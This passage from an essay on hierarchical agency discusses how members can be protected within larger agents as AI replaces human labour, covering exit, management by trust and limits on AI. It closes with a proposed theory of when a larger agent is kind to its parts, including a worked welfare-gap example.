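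*Exit* works both as a threat and as a refuge. The threat works only if the larger agent needs the members who might leave, so it weakens as AI replaces them. Leaving can still protect members who aren't needed, but it requires land, energy and the ability to live apart. Uruk's potters had lost that ability. Cells may have lost theirs by acquiring traits that tie them to life in a group, a process that *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* describes as a ratchet. McShea notes, however, that many lineages have gone back to solitary life. AI and robots might let a small community make most of what it needs, which would partly reverse the dependence that specialisation created among city-dwellers. The community would still be dependent if it had to buy its chips and software from outside.

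A whole can also *manage by trust*. It chooses members for their values and judgement, tells them what it wants to achieve and lets them decide how, as Nordbat 2's commanders did with their units in Bosnia. This can help the whole as well as its members, since rules strict enough to prevent every bad decision usually prevent many good ones. But the whole can withdraw this freedom whenever it wants. If AI lets head office watch every decision with little effort, head office saves less by trusting its members. Selecting people for their values can also go too far, because a group that admits only those who already agree with it gives up little control by letting them decide.

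Of these arrangements, only exit can protect people without the larger agent's cooperation, and it is the hardest to keep once people have specialised. The others need courts, armies or officials that the larger agent can't simply replace. Laws that require human oversight or tax AI are also hard to sustain, because the more they reduce profits, the more firms and countries gain by avoiding them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps and say these limits need international coordination.

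### When is a larger agent kind to its parts?

Kulveit hopes that a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency could eventually express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. Within their own minds, for example, some people suppress many of their desires, which he calls an internal dictatorship. He tries instead to let his desires cooperate, so that each can trust the whole. The same theory might distinguish a family from a cult, or show which changes in someone's values are fair.

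To judge how a subagent fares inside a larger agent, we first have to define what is good for the subagent. One candidate measure is the welfare gap in the pooling theory of Lee, Kondor and Ngo, which compares how a member fares in the group with how it would fare if it decided alone. Suppose Ann gives pizza an 80 percent chance and curry and sushi 10 percent each, while her group gives curry 80 percent and the others 10 percent each. Her welfare gap is about −1.46, so the group serves her badly. If the group persuades her to adopt its distribution, the gap becomes zero even though dinner is the same, so a cult could close its members' welfare gaps by changing what they want.

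A theory of kindness therefore also needs a rule for how a larger agent may change the goals of the smaller agents inside it. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems evaluate people's future agency separately from their present wishes and treat any loss of it as a harm. In Ann's case, this would mean asking whether she could still get pizza if she wanted it again. They acknowledge that doing this for everyone may take too much computation to be feasible.

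Kindness sometimes means removing an option, as when a parent stops a child from running into traffic and so protects many later options. The theory would need a way to weigh such losses against each other, and one part's interests against another's. It would also need criteria for which goals deserve support, because a body that supported a tumour's goals would soon kill all its other cells.
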